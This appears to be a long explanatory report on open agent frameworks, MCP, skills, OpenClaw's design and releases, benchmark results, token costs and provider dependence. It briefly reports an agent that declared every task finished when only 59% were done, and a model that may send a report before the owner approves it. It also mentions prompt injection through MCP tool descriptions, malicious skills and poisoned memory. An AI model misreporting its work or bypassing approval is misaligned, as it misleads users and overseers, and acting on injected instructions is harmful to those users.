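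LangChain and AutoGen worked well for building a first version quickly, but problems appeared later. About 42% of developers said LangChain's layers of code hindered them once their needs became complex or unusual, and some said a single change required working through seven layers. About 31% of projects using AutoGen had difficulty connecting their own tools. AutoGen 0.4 was also incompatible with version 0.2, which split its community among several competing packages.

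LangGraph's pauses for human approval made it attractive for finance and medicine, but it remained closely tied to LangChain and handled workflows that change while running poorly. CrewAI suited beginners. The study contradicts itself on CrewAI's documentation, calling it insufficient in one paragraph and excellent in the summary of the same passage. None of the ten frameworks did well on performance, and poor caching was a common complaint.

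The study also classifies the 8,710 discussions from its wider sample by type of problem. In about 8% of cases, agents or tools kept calling one another until the software reached its limit on repetitions. Most of these loops (72%) arose in interactions between an agent and an external tool. Agents in shared conversations often answered the same message twice or kept passing material around after the task was finished. The study attributes 64% of these redundant exchanges to missing relevance checks and missing "cooling" rules, which would stop an agent from replying again immediately.

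These percentages are less reliable than they look. The introduction gives 25.6% as the share of problems involving task termination, but the results give 21.63% and use 25.61% for problems connecting APIs and outside services. Performance problems account for 25% in one place and 16.03% in another. The finding that 96% of the most popular projects combine two or more frameworks is also hard to reconcile with the study's own table. The popular group is the top quarter, or about 394 projects, yet the table counts the ten frameworks only 199 times across all 1,575. The 96% must include other software or describe a smaller group, so it is weak support for the idea that most developers need several orchestration kits.

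OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o did much of the summarising and sorting, and human reviewers checked a portion. Half of the framework discussions concern LangChain and only 224 concern CrewAI. Projects were found by searching for framework names, which could have matched unrelated projects for names as common as Swarm and Camel. Criticism in the paper is sometimes directed at "Swarms", the name of a different project. People also tend to open a discussion when something breaks, so the counts don't measure how often a framework fails.

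The study's data end before LangChain and LangGraph reached version 1.0 and before Microsoft replaced AutoGen, so some complaints in the study are out of date. One is that CrewAI lacks validation, but developers can now attach a checking function to each CrewAI task.

Comparing kits' GitHub stars with the number of projects they appear in is more reliable, because it uses simple counts. MetaGPT, which imitates a software company with agents as its staff, had 59,200 stars but appeared in two of the 1,575 projects, while LangGraph had 20,600 stars and appeared in 26. A developer choosing a kit would learn more from how many projects depend on it than from its stars, which measure attention.

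### What MCP and skills standardise

Every outside service has its own programming interface. Without a common standard, connecting ten harnesses to twenty services could require 200 separate connectors. With the Model Context Protocol, each harness needs one client and each service needs one server, for a total of 30 pieces of software.

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. An MCP server sends the harness a list of its tools, with a name, a description and the accepted inputs for each. The harness gives this list to the model, forwards the model's tool call to the server and returns the result. The standard also defines how servers offer documents and prewritten prompts, and how to log in to servers over the internet.

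The builder still has to decide which tools to give the model, which calls need the user's approval and where to keep passwords. They must also decide whether to trust the server, since its tool descriptions reach the model as text and can contain a prompt injection.

Tool descriptions also take up space in the prompt. Among 399 comments on MCP, Wang and colleagues found a report of prompts that had grown to about 11,700 tokens, 40% of them MCP instructions. Another user found that LibreChat, an open chat program, rejected a tool because its description was longer than 1,200 characters. Others complained that a settings file containing credentials synchronised to the cloud. Wang and colleagues credit MCP with raising engineers' productivity by about 20% in one open agent, Goose, but cite only community feedback as confirmation.

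A skill, by contrast, gives the model a method. Anthropic released the Agent Skills format for Claude in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December. A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also contain scripts and reference documents. A skill for the restaurant owner's report might read:

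```
---
name: supplier-comparison
description: Compare suppliers' prices and terms in a one-page report.
---
1. Use each supplier's own pricing page, never a reseller's.
2. Record the price, the contract length and today's date.
3. If a price is missing, write "not published".
4. Show the draft to the user before sending it.
```

The harness first shows the model only each skill's name and description. If a skill fits the task, the model opens its full instructions, and it reads further documents only when the task requires them. An agent can therefore have dozens of skills without filling its context.

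The format specifies how to write and load a skill. The harness determines whether the necessary tools exist and whether a skill's scripts run in a sandbox, and the user has to judge whether the author is trustworthy. The fourth instruction above is much weaker than the approval step in the LangGraph design. A model will usually follow the instruction, but it can still send the report before the owner approves it, whereas the graph has no path to "send" that bypasses the owner.

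### OpenClaw, from a message to a scheduled job

OpenClaw assembles these parts into a finished agent. Suppose the restaurant owner sends it a Telegram message: "Every Friday at nine, check the three booking services' prices and tell me if any have changed."

The message arrives at the Gateway, a program that runs continuously on the owner's computer. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, as it stood in May 2026, one Gateway per machine handles all the messaging channels, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and iMessage. The owner's other devices also connect to it, so a phone, for example, can give the agent access to its camera or location. By default the Gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, and a new device elsewhere needs the owner's approval. Programs must attach a unique key to each request to send a message, so that the Gateway doesn't send it twice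 if the request is repeated.

The Gateway also checks who is writing. By default, a stranger who sends a direct message receives a pairing code and can't reach the agent until the owner approves the code.

Once the message is through, OpenClaw runs the same loop as other agents. It runs one agent unless the user sets up more, though an agent can start further sessions and send them messages. The user can also switch models. A later release, *v2026.9.2*, added support for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. It also helps users install a model on their own computer and tests whether that model can use tools. OpenClaw's developers warn that in the main session the agent's tools act directly on the host machine unless the user has configured a sandbox.

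Skills tell the agent how to do particular jobs. The owner could save the supplier-comparison file above in OpenClaw's skills folder or install a skill someone else wrote, though some of those have been malicious.

OpenClaw stores the agent's memory in plain text files. Its *Memory overview* says, "The model only remembers what gets saved to disk." USER.md holds the owner's preferences, and MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions. Both load at the start of a session. Daily notes hold the details, and only those from today and yesterday load automatically. The owner can correct the files in any text editor and keep them when changing models.

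In OpenClaw, a scheduled process called "dreaming" moves useful material from recent notes into MEMORY.md. It scores each item and promotes those that have come up often enough and in varied enough searches. It excludes items from untrusted sources because a poisoned memory would return in every later session. If MEMORY.md grows too long, OpenClaw leaves the file intact but shortens the copy it gives the model, so an old decision can be missing from the model's context.

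OpenClaw saves the Friday check as a scheduled job, which survives a restart. (A separate "heartbeat" wakes the agent at intervals to check whether anything needs attention, but it isn't meant for exact times.) When the job starts, the model opens the skill, reads the three pricing pages and looks for last week's figures. Those are in a daily note that OpenClaw doesn't load automatically, so the model has to search for it. If the model finds the note and a price has changed, OpenClaw sends the owner a Telegram message.

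The owner might add, "Never sign up for a trial without asking me," and the agent might save that in memory. But the saved memory is another instruction that the model might not follow. OpenClaw's documentation says that memory "does not enforce policy" and directs users to approval settings and sandboxes for firm limits.

### What changed in version 2.0

OpenClaw released version 2.0 on August 30, 2026. According to the project's own account, *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026), the release included work from 933 contributors and more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed code changes), about half of all the changes OpenClaw had ever accepted. The project had been releasing a version every couple of days, but it paused releases for nearly seven weeks to finish this one.

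OpenClaw became easier to set up. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists an Anthropic API key, a machine that stays on and some comfort with the command line among its requirements. The version 2.0 installer looks for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, keys and local models the user already has, and leaves most other settings until after the first conversation. The developers also rebuilt the browser app, where users can now watch the agent work in real time.

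Shared cloud sessions let several people work with the same agent. Rudolph says the OpenClaw team needed them because it could not hand over a task without losing the agent's context. According to the notes on everyday use in OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (version 2.0), some work can also run on a cloud machine or another paired computer and return to the main one later. A "self-hosted" agent may therefore do part of its work on a rented server.

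In the security notes for *v2026.8.1*, OpenClaw's developers say that an approval now applies only to the exact request, command, session and person that received it. They also say OpenClaw can pass passwords to supported destinations without showing them to the model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) points out that users must still protect the installation from the open internet and set up strong authentication themselves.

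Version 2.0 also lets an eligible personal agent recall relevant material from its other private conversations, according to the memory notes in OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*. Users can delete what the agent has derived from a conversation, but this does not delete the conversation itself or any copies outside OpenClaw.

Groups need to take particular care with the default settings. Another OpenClaw release changed the defaults so that an agent with the right tools can look through other agents' conversations, even those with different people, unless someone narrows the settings. A couple planning a holiday might welcome this, but a restaurant's manager and staff might not. OpenClaw advises users who don't trust one another to run separate Gateways.

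## How do open tools compare with proprietary agents in performance and cost?

OpenClaw and Browser Use are free to download, and with a strong model they score about as well as many proprietary agents. The exact difference is hard to determine because few tests compare open and closed harnesses using the same model on the same tasks. The tokens for a browser task can cost from about 10 cents to several dollars. For someone with a few tasks a week, the hours spent on setup and repairs probably matter more than the cost of tokens or a subscription.

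### Public tests

Müller, in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, calls Online-Mind2Web the most widely reported test of browser agents. It has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, such as finding full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. The OSU NLP Group at Ohio State University, which runs the test, rates a task as easy if a person needed up to five steps and hard if it took eleven or more. Success is judged either by human reviewers or by WebJudge, a language-model grader whose verdicts match human ones about 86% of the time.

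*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) showed that agents did badly when the test first appeared. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, and most of the others did no better than SeeAct, a simple research agent from early 2024 that scored 30.7%. Many had much higher reported scores on an older test, WebVoyager. But according to Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*, an agent that only searched Google and clicked one link could score 51% on WebVoyager. Browser Use had also removed tasks it considered outdated before publishing its WebVoyager score.

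By August 2026 the best agents were close to the maximum score on Online-Mind2Web. Two commercial agents lead the list kept by Careerflow, which grades submissions for a fee: Hark's Handoff with 97.7% and Yutori's Navigator with 97.3%. Müller, who runs Browser Use, reports 97% for its cloud agent, but Browser Use built the grader itself. OpenAI reported 93% for GPT-5.4 using a different grader, and Steel's *Online-Mind2Web* warns against comparing the two scores directly. Agent Browser Protocol, an open-source project, scored 90.5% with Claude Opus 4.6 according to Steel and 86% according to Müller. Since these sources differ by 4.5 points on the same agent, a lead of that size doesn't mean much.

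OSWorld-Verified tests agents on a Linux desktop, with 369 tasks in spreadsheets, creative programs and system settings. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results up to August 7. An agent framework from Intelligence Indeed, whose entry links to a public code repository, led with 90.2%, and Claude Fable 5 on its own scored 86.0%. People score about 72%, according to gentic.news. The framework could run code as well as use the screen, while Fable 5 could not run code, and each agent's score comes from a single run.

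The newer OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long workflows, and scores depend heavily on whether partly finished work counts. Steel lists Simular's agent Sai at 73.0% with partial credit, but Sai fully completed only 28.25% of the workflows, at $15.70 per task. On Macs, the open harness OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 led MacAgentBench in June 2026, scoring 73.7% on 676 tasks in 25 applications, according to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*.

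Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, compared open and closed browser agents. They tested five commercial products and the Browser Use library on 198 tasks that spanned several websites, and counted a task as a success only if the agent met every requirement.

| Agent | Full success | Partial credit | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 8.0% | 23.0% | 5.3 |
| Fellou | 7.0% | 24.0% | 22.1 |
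| Comet | 6.0% | 48.0% | 6.5 |
| Genspark | 5.0% | 16.0% | 1.7 |
| Dia | 4.0% | 19.0% | 1.1 |
| Browser Use, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.0% | 21.0% | 29.9 |
| Browser Use, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.9% | 25.0% | not recorded |
| Browser Use, GPT-5 | 2.0% | 15.0% | 15.3 |
| Graduate students | 10.0% | 35.0% | 16.3 |

Most of the differences in full success could be due to chance, but Comet's lead on partial credit is too large for that. Browser Use was clearly slower than most of the products. Several of the authors worked at Fellou, one of the companies in the test. They tested the commercial products in late 2025, so both the products and Browser Use have changed a good deal since.

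*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam et al., 2026) tests agents on 110 tasks that involve researching a topic online and presenting the findings in a Google document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Proprietary harnesses did better than open ones, although the best agent fully completed fewer than 3% of the tasks. The researchers corrected their grading scripts using documents made by Comet, so the scripts may suit Comet's output slightly better than other agents'.

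### Browser Use's own tests

Browser Use also publishes tests it designed, and it sells a hosted agent that competes in them. The first, BU Bench V1, appeared in January 2026 with 100 tasks, 20 written by the company and the rest taken from four existing tests. According to Yue (2026) in *Browser Agent Benchmark*, the team ran the candidate tasks many times and dropped those that were too easy or that no agent had completed. A Gemini model marks each run pass or fail, and it agreed with human graders on 87% of 200 runs.

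At launch, the hosted agent scored 78%, while the open library scored 62% with Claude Opus 4.6. The hosted agent used a different model, a different harness and browsers that are better at getting past bot checks, so the 16-point gap can't be attributed to any one of them. In June, the open library scored 80% with Claude Fable 5. On 100 tasks, that is too close to 78% to count as a win, but it shows that a customer could match the hosted agent by running a stronger model in the free library. The run was expensive, though, and Browser Use put its cost at $580.87, or nearly $6 per task.

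The current version of the benchmark has 180 tasks on live websites, and a model scores each result from 0 to 100 against a checklist. Browser Use's *Best model for browser agents* (2026), updated on October 29, gives GPT-6.1 Sol the top score of 81.3, at $1.92 per task. Browser Use's own model scored 72.9 at $0.11. The company points out that no other model scored higher at that price or below, though DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 74.0 at $0.12. The outside models ran in BrowserCode, an open-source harness, and the company's model in Browser Use, so even this table compares model-harness pairs, not models alone.

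Unlike those two tests, a separate shopping test on 500 online stores includes finished products from other companies. In Browser Use's *Benchmarks*, the company's hosted agent scores 91.8% and "Dot", presumably OpenAI's agent, scores 72.6%, but the company notes that the graders differed.

### Separating the model from the harness

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton University project, ran the same models through two open harnesses, Browser Use and SeeAct, on all 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks. These scores come from its *Online Mind2Web* and *SeeAct* pages:

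| Model | In Browser Use | In SeeAct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.0% | 42.3% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.0% | 26.7% |

Across all ten model settings on the leaderboard, the two harnesses have almost the same average, 32.2% for Browser Use and 33.4% for SeeAct. But OpenAI's reasoning models scored at least ten points higher in SeeAct, while every other model did better in Browser Use. Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5 in Browser Use but lost to it in SeeAct, so which one looks like the better web model depends on the harness. The models are from 2025. Each ran only once, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

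Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used these data to work out how far a ranking of models can be trusted. Their measure runs from 0 to 1, and with an unlimited number of tasks it becomes:

```
reliability = M / (M + F/h)
```

Here *M* is how much the models differ regardless of harness, *F* is how much the results depend on which model is paired with which harness, and *h* is the number of harnesses tested. The number of tasks no longer appears, so adding tasks can't fix a test that uses too few harnesses. For Online-Mind2Web the estimate is 0.148, and infinitely many tasks would raise it only to 0.153. Rankings of complete systems, each with a fixed model and harness, were far more dependable, at 0.935 or above on all nine of the leaderboard's tests. Such a leaderboard is therefore useful to a company choosing between finished agents, but the company can't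 safely use it to pick a model for a different harness.

On OSWorld-Verified, with a 100-step limit, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 66.0% and 76.3% depending on the framework it ran in. A framework can also raise its score by trying each task several times. The open-source framework Agent S3, running GPT-5, scored 62.6% with one attempt per task and 69.9% when it chose the best of ten.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three open coding harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The choice of harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for differences between the tasks. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a coding harness and 34% in a general-purpose one. Most likely, the harness makes a large difference only when it lacks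 something the job requires.

A harness can also change how a model approaches a task. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined agents that reproduce the results of published research. Claude Opus 4.5 used its vision to read files 62% of the time in an open harness called CORE-Agent, but only 3% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code. When the original code failed, repairing it worked 96% of the time, compared with 68% for rewriting it. Models repaired the code far more often in Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding harness, than in CORE-Agent.

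The choice of harness or browser tool often affects cost more than success. In *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026), the same small model used about 495,000 tokens per web task in one harness and 55,000 in another, where it also succeeded more often. Browser Use compared browser tools for coding agents on the same 100 tasks. A task cost 4.2 cents with its own Browser Harness, 6.6 cents with Playwright MCP and 9.7 cents with Chrome DevTools MCP.

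When a company changes the model and the harness together, outsiders can't tell which one helped. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra with an updated Codex harness finished web tasks 1.9 times as fast as the previous model in the previous setup. Someone who uses Astra in an open browser library might get most of that gain or very little. Most comparisons between an open tool and a finished product have the same problem.

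### What a 25-step task costs

With an open harness and a paid model, the cost of one attempt is:

```
C = N × (I × p_in + O × p_out) / 1,000,000 + b × t
```

*N* is the number of steps, *I* and *O* are the tokens the model reads and writes at each step, and *p_in* and *p_out* are the prices per million input and output tokens. The last part is the hourly price of a hosted browser, *b*, times the hours used, *t*.

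A 25-step task would cost about $1.70, nearly all of it for reading pages, if the model read 12,600 tokens per step, the level at which Vardanyan's trimmed history settled, and wrote 200. gentic.news listed Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the first half of 2026, at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, so reading would cost $1.58 and writing 13 cents. A cloud browser from Browser Use costs 2 cents an hour, so ten minutes would add less than half a cent, plus network traffic.

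A harness that kept every old page would cost far more. If each page takes 10,000 tokens, the model reads 10,000 tokens at the first step, 20,000 at the second and 250,000 at the last, for a total of 3.25 million. At full price, those tokens cost $16.25. If the provider charged a tenth of the price for text it had recently processed, the total would be about $2.75.

Cheaper models reduce the cost considerably. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) ran 152 tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash in OpenManus, an open harness, for $17.88. The tasks averaged 7.8 steps, so each step cost about 1.5 cents. At that rate, 25 steps would cost 38 cents, though longer tasks may well cost more per step. The costs recorded in *WebArena-Pro* (2026), including retries, average 55 cents per task for Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, $1.29 for Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and $2.30 for the open harness OpenCode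 with Qwen 3.8 Max Prime.

Failed attempts also cost money. If each attempt costs *C*, a share *s* of attempts succeed, and the user repeats the failures, the average cost of a success is *C*/*s*. At a 75% success rate, the $1.70 task costs an average of $2.27 per success. The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, which is too optimistic if the website blocks the agent every time. It also assumes someone notices the failure. In Emelyanov and colleagues' tests, one agent declared every task finished when it had completed only 59% of them.

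Subscriptions are harder to price because their limits keep changing. For example, a $20 monthly subscription might allow 40 tasks, the quota that ChatGPT agent gave Plus subscribers before OpenAI withdrew it. If the open tool takes four hours to set up, spread over a year, and one hour a month to maintain, and the user's time is worth $40 an hour, that time adds about $53 a month to the open tool's cost.

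| Before retries | 40 tasks a month | 1,000 tasks a month |
|---|---|---|
| Open harness, Claude Opus 4.8 | $121 | about $1,750 |
| Open harness, Gemini 3.8 Flash | $68 | about $430 |
| Subscription, $20 for 40 tasks | $20 | $500 for 25 accounts, if allowed |

At 40 tasks a month, the subscription is much cheaper, and would be even if the cheap model were free, because the user's own time costs more than the tokens. At 1,000 tasks, the open setup with the cheap model is slightly cheaper. Its advantage grows if the tasks repeat, since saved runs need few or no model calls. As a middle option, OpenClaw can use some ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, which gives the user an open harness at a more predictable price.

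### Choosing between them

Speed depends more on the model and its settings than on whether the harness is open. In Browser Use's October results, GPT-6.1 Sol took a median of 4.6 minutes per task at low effort and 14.3 minutes at high effort, which raised its score by less than seven points. Closed systems are also slow on long desktop tasks. OpenAI reports roughly 40 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0.

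Neither open tools nor proprietary agents are reliable enough to run unsupervised on a task where a mistake would be expensive. With an open harness, a developer can add a check in code, such as looking for a booking reference on the final page. Subscribers to a proprietary agent have to rely on the vendor's checks, but the vendor also repairs the agent when a popular website changes.

An open harness offers more privacy only if the rest of the system also protects the user's data. With a hosted model, the provider still receives whatever the harness sends it, which may include the contents of an inbox. A small firm with a badly secured server could easily have less privacy than it would with a well-run commercial product.

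The AI Agent Index describes users of the self-run Browser Use library as designers and testers of the agent as well as its operators, while cloud customers only operate it. A developer who runs the library can add tools, change the instructions and switch models when prices fall, but also has to find out why the agent stopped working. Help usually comes from documentation and other users unless the developer pays for a hosted service.

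A subscription is the better choice for someone who wants a dinner booked or a few products compared each week, and the safer one for an office with no technical staff. An open library suits a developer who is building browser automation into a product, or a firm that runs the same job hundreds of times and can test it properly. People with confidential records have a good reason to run everything locally if a model that fits on their hardware can do the work. Any of these users would learn more before choosing by running 30 of their own tasks through two or three systems and checking every result by hand than by comparing leaderboard scores a few points apart.

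## Who can build agents now, and on whom do they still depend?

Open-source frameworks let more people build agents, though download figures probably overstate the increase. One programmer started OpenClaw, people with no background in software have contributed to it, and companies as large as Microsoft and Tencent now build on it. But most builders still pay one of a few companies to run the model, and in 2026 Anthropic changed the terms for OpenClaw users at very short notice.

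### From a weekend project to Microsoft and Tencent

Peter Steinberger wrote the first version of OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. By August 26, 2026, it had about 388,000 stars, 81,000 forks (copies of the code under other people's accounts) and more than 80,000 commits (saved changes), according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. GitHub calls OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the site's history. Its star growth slowed from about 17,600 a week up to the start of March to about 5,600 a week from then until late August.

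Some of the new contributors were not programmers. Vincent Koc, the project's chief architect, told GitHub that "a good proportion" of the first-time contributions it accepted came from people who had a specific problem to solve. They had an agent write the change, and the project's maintainers helped them finish it. This is some of the best evidence that open tools let more people build, but Koc gave no number. The newcomers also depended on a coding agent, which usually means a paid model, and on free help from an expert.

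Writing code for OpenClaw has become much easier, which has brought in a lot of junk and made it harder for maintainers to decide which code to accept. Some contributors ran automated systems that searched the project for issues and opened hundreds of pull requests. Others copied existing pull requests to collect the badges OpenClaw gave for accepted changes, because maintainers treated those badges as a sign of trust. One company used an automated pull request to advertise its product. The maintainers now look for screenshots, tests and transcripts of the contributor's conversation with the agent.

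Evidence about freelancers and small firms is mostly anecdotal. Some use OpenClaw to research possible customers, audit their websites and update sales records. A few small companies have also helped build it. Brad Groux, who runs the firm Digital Meld, became a maintainer after asking whether OpenClaw had a plugin for Microsoft Teams.

Large companies' use of OpenClaw is better documented. Tencent and the Chinese AI company Z.ai had announced services based on OpenClaw by March 2026, and other Chinese developers adapted it to DeepSeek's models and local messaging apps. Several local governments in China offered to support an industry around OpenClaw, even as the national government restricted its use in state bodies. OpenClaw reported in its July announcement of its foundation that Tencent supplies full-time maintainers and that Microsoft built Scout, an always-on agent for businesses, on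 OpenClaw's code. These companies could have written their own harness, but the open licence saved them time and gave them a product that many people already knew.

### What the figures count

A GitHub star shows only that someone with an account clicked a button, not that they installed the software or use it. The earlier example of MetaGPT shows how wide the gap between stars and use can be. Forks are slightly better evidence of use, but programmers routinely fork a project just to propose a small correction.

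Download counts can overstate how many people use a tool. When Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol in December 2025, *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits and 10,000 active servers, or about 9,700 downloads per server each month. Client programs and private servers must explain part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from automated systems that download the package again each time they test or install a program, so one busy company could account for thousands of downloads without adding any users.

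OpenClaw's own figure is the hardest to interpret. According to the July announcement, 4.5 million "new claws" are born every week, or 234 million a year, but the announcement doesn't define a claw. If the word means an agent or an installation, one person can create many of them, and an automated test can create and delete thousands. The foundation also counts nearly 30,000 sign-ups for 34 OpenClaw events in 16 countries over five months. That number is much smaller, but it's better evidence of committed interest because sign-ups are harder to produce by accident.

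*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. "Experimenting" can mean one employee's trial. The figure also predates OpenClaw and doesn't separate open tools from closed ones.

Together, the figures suggest that interest in open agents is very high and that at least thousands of people have built something with them. They don't measure how many of those people would otherwise have been unable to build an agent.

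### What still keeps people out

To use LangGraph or Browser Use, a developer has to be able to program, or at least to supervise a coding agent and notice when it goes wrong. OpenClaw requires less technical skill, but in January 2026 one of its maintainers warned that it was "far too dangerous" for anyone who couldn't understand how to run a command line. Version 2.0 has since removed much of the need for the command line, which had kept out some inexperienced users. Someone who can now install OpenClaw in a few minutes may not know what a sandbox is, or that OpenClaw's main session runs without one by default.

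The developers can't fully settle this with better defaults. They told GitHub that users complained when they tightened limits on which files an agent could access, but that looser limits could expose the project to security incidents. A cautious default also stops helping once a user switches it off to get a task done.

Model fees matter most to heavy users. The restaurant owner's Friday price check would probably cost less than a dollar at the prices used earlier. An analyst at the research firm Forrester paid $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 over 30 days, for coding, reviewing documents, reorganising files and similar work, according to the firm's *OpenClaw Is Dead*. Cawley (2026), in *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*, reported that Steinberger claimed to have used the $10 million in a single month, apparently at OpenAI's expense. A student or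 small charity can copy Steinberger's code but could not afford that much usage.

Upkeep is easier to overlook because it comes later. Boysel (2026), in *Agentic AI Momentum Report*, tracked 116 open agent projects and found about 9,200 unpatched, publicly catalogued software vulnerabilities in June 2026, roughly 2.6 times as many as in December. The average project in the group that includes frameworks had about 137. Wider use of automated scanning accounts for some of the increase, and a flaw in a component that an agent never uses may do no harm. The vendor of a finished product works out which flaws matter, but the owner of a self-built agent has to do this themselves and may not have looked at the agent since setting it up.

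### Whether easy products reach more people

Defenders of proprietary agents can reply that most people don't want to build anything. They want a table booked or a report written, and an agent that comes with an account they already have will reach them sooner than any set of tools for building one. This is very likely true of which agents people use, though good numbers are scarce here too. Staufer and colleagues selected their 30 agents by search volume, GitHub stars and the size or standing of the developer, none of which measures how many people use an agent.

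Of those 30 agents, 23 were fully closed and seven had an open framework or harness, among them Browser Use, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. These counts do not measure market share. The index covered only agents that work with little configuration and no programming, which excludes kits such as LangGraph by design. It also stopped at the end of 2025, before OpenClaw became popular.

The reply has some force even for building agents. Thirteen of the 30 were business platforms, and eight of these had a visual editor in which staff assemble an agent from blocks. Customers of HubSpot's Breeze fill in the fields of a ready-made prompt. An office manager who would never install a Python library could make a useful agent this way in an afternoon, as long as HubSpot foresaw the job and the data is already in HubSpot.

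Open kits therefore help people who want to supply agents more than those who only want to use one. A two-person company can adapt an MIT-licensed harness to dental practices or shipping forms and sell the result to customers who never see the kit. It doesn't need a platform's permission or have to share revenue with one. Microsoft Scout works in much the same way on a far larger scale, and many of its users will depend on OpenClaw's code without having chosen it.

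### Other people's models and servers

Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The main exceptions were agents from Chinese developers that run their own models. Nine of the 30 agents explicitly let customers choose among providers, which makes it easier to leave one company but does little to reduce dependence on these few providers as a group. A price rise, an outage or a decline in a model's safety can affect dozens of agents at once, including competing ones.

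Builders may also depend on whoever maintains the harness. Browser Use, Browserbase and Dify all give away code and sell hosting. The hosting revenue pays for programmers, and some of these projects might not exist without it. It also gives the companies a reason to steer users towards the paid service, as Browser Use does with its default settings and Dify with its licence.

Boysel measures how much a project depends on its main contributors. The first step is to find the smallest group of organisations that together made at least half of all contributions. The risk score is then:

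```
risk = the group's share of all contributions / number of organisations in the group
```

If one company made 90% of the contributions, the score is 0.9. If it takes three companies to account for more than half, and together they made 54%, the score is 0.18. Boysel finds that a single organisation dominates LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, while contributions to MCP and the open agent goose are spread more evenly. The foundation that published Boysel's report hosts MCP and goose, so it is partly grading its own projects. The score also measures contributions rather than control over decisions, and OpenClaw's experience with copied pull requests suggests that contribution counts are easy to inflate.

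### When Anthropic changed the terms

Until April 2026, many people ran OpenClaw on a Claude subscription, paying a flat monthly fee for an allowance that the agent shared with the chatbot. Anthropic ended this on April 4. In an email quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*, the company told subscribers that they could no longer use their subscription limits for "third-party harnesses including OpenClaw" because such tools put "an outsized strain on our systems". People could still use Claude in OpenClaw, but they had to pay by the token or buy extra credit.

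The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reported that thousands of users faced costs up to 50 times higher. A 50-fold increase must be close to the worst case. If the Forrester analyst had been paying $200 a month, a bill of $25 to $50 a day would have been about four to seven times as much. The analyst still called the cost unacceptable.

Anthropic had a reasonable commercial argument. A flat fee works when most subscribers use much less than their limit, and an agent that runs all day breaks that assumption. Steinberger called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. He was not a neutral critic, since he had joined OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, two months earlier, but part of his objection is valid. Anthropic said it was giving priority to its core products, which include its own agent, Claude Code. Subscribers could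 therefore run Claude Code at the flat rate but had to pay separately to use the other harness.

Anthropic's terms kept changing. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* reports that in May Anthropic announced a monthly credit for outside agents of $20 to $200, depending on the subscription plan. Usage would be charged against the credit at ordinary token prices, and unused credit would expire. The largest credit would have lasted the Forrester analyst between four and eight days. On June 15 Anthropic paused the change. A notice in Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says that "for now" third-party apps still draw on subscription limits. A second notice, from October 7, adds monthly API credits to some plans and says that Anthropic's own agent kit still draws on the subscription when the user is signed in with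 it, but doesn't mention third-party apps.

Outside harnesses are back on the flat rate, at least under the June notice. Nobody who built a business on that rate in March could have predicted the next six months, and the six months after that can't be safely predicted either. Occasional users face much less risk, since someone like the restaurant owner could move the Friday check to token pricing and pay very little.

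### How far open-weight models offer an exit

Switching providers used to mean rewriting code, because each company has a different interface for calling its models. *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a partial remedy called Open Responses, a common template for these interfaces. Software can move between providers that follow the template without major changes. OpenAI donated the template and modelled it on its own interface, so it will be easiest to adopt in programs that already use OpenAI's models.

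A common interface lets developers keep their code when they switch models, but it does not preserve the agent's performance. The ranking of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 reversed when researchers moved them from one browser harness to another, and a new model may respond differently to the same prompts. Anyone planning to switch would need to test the second model on their own tasks before the first becomes too expensive.

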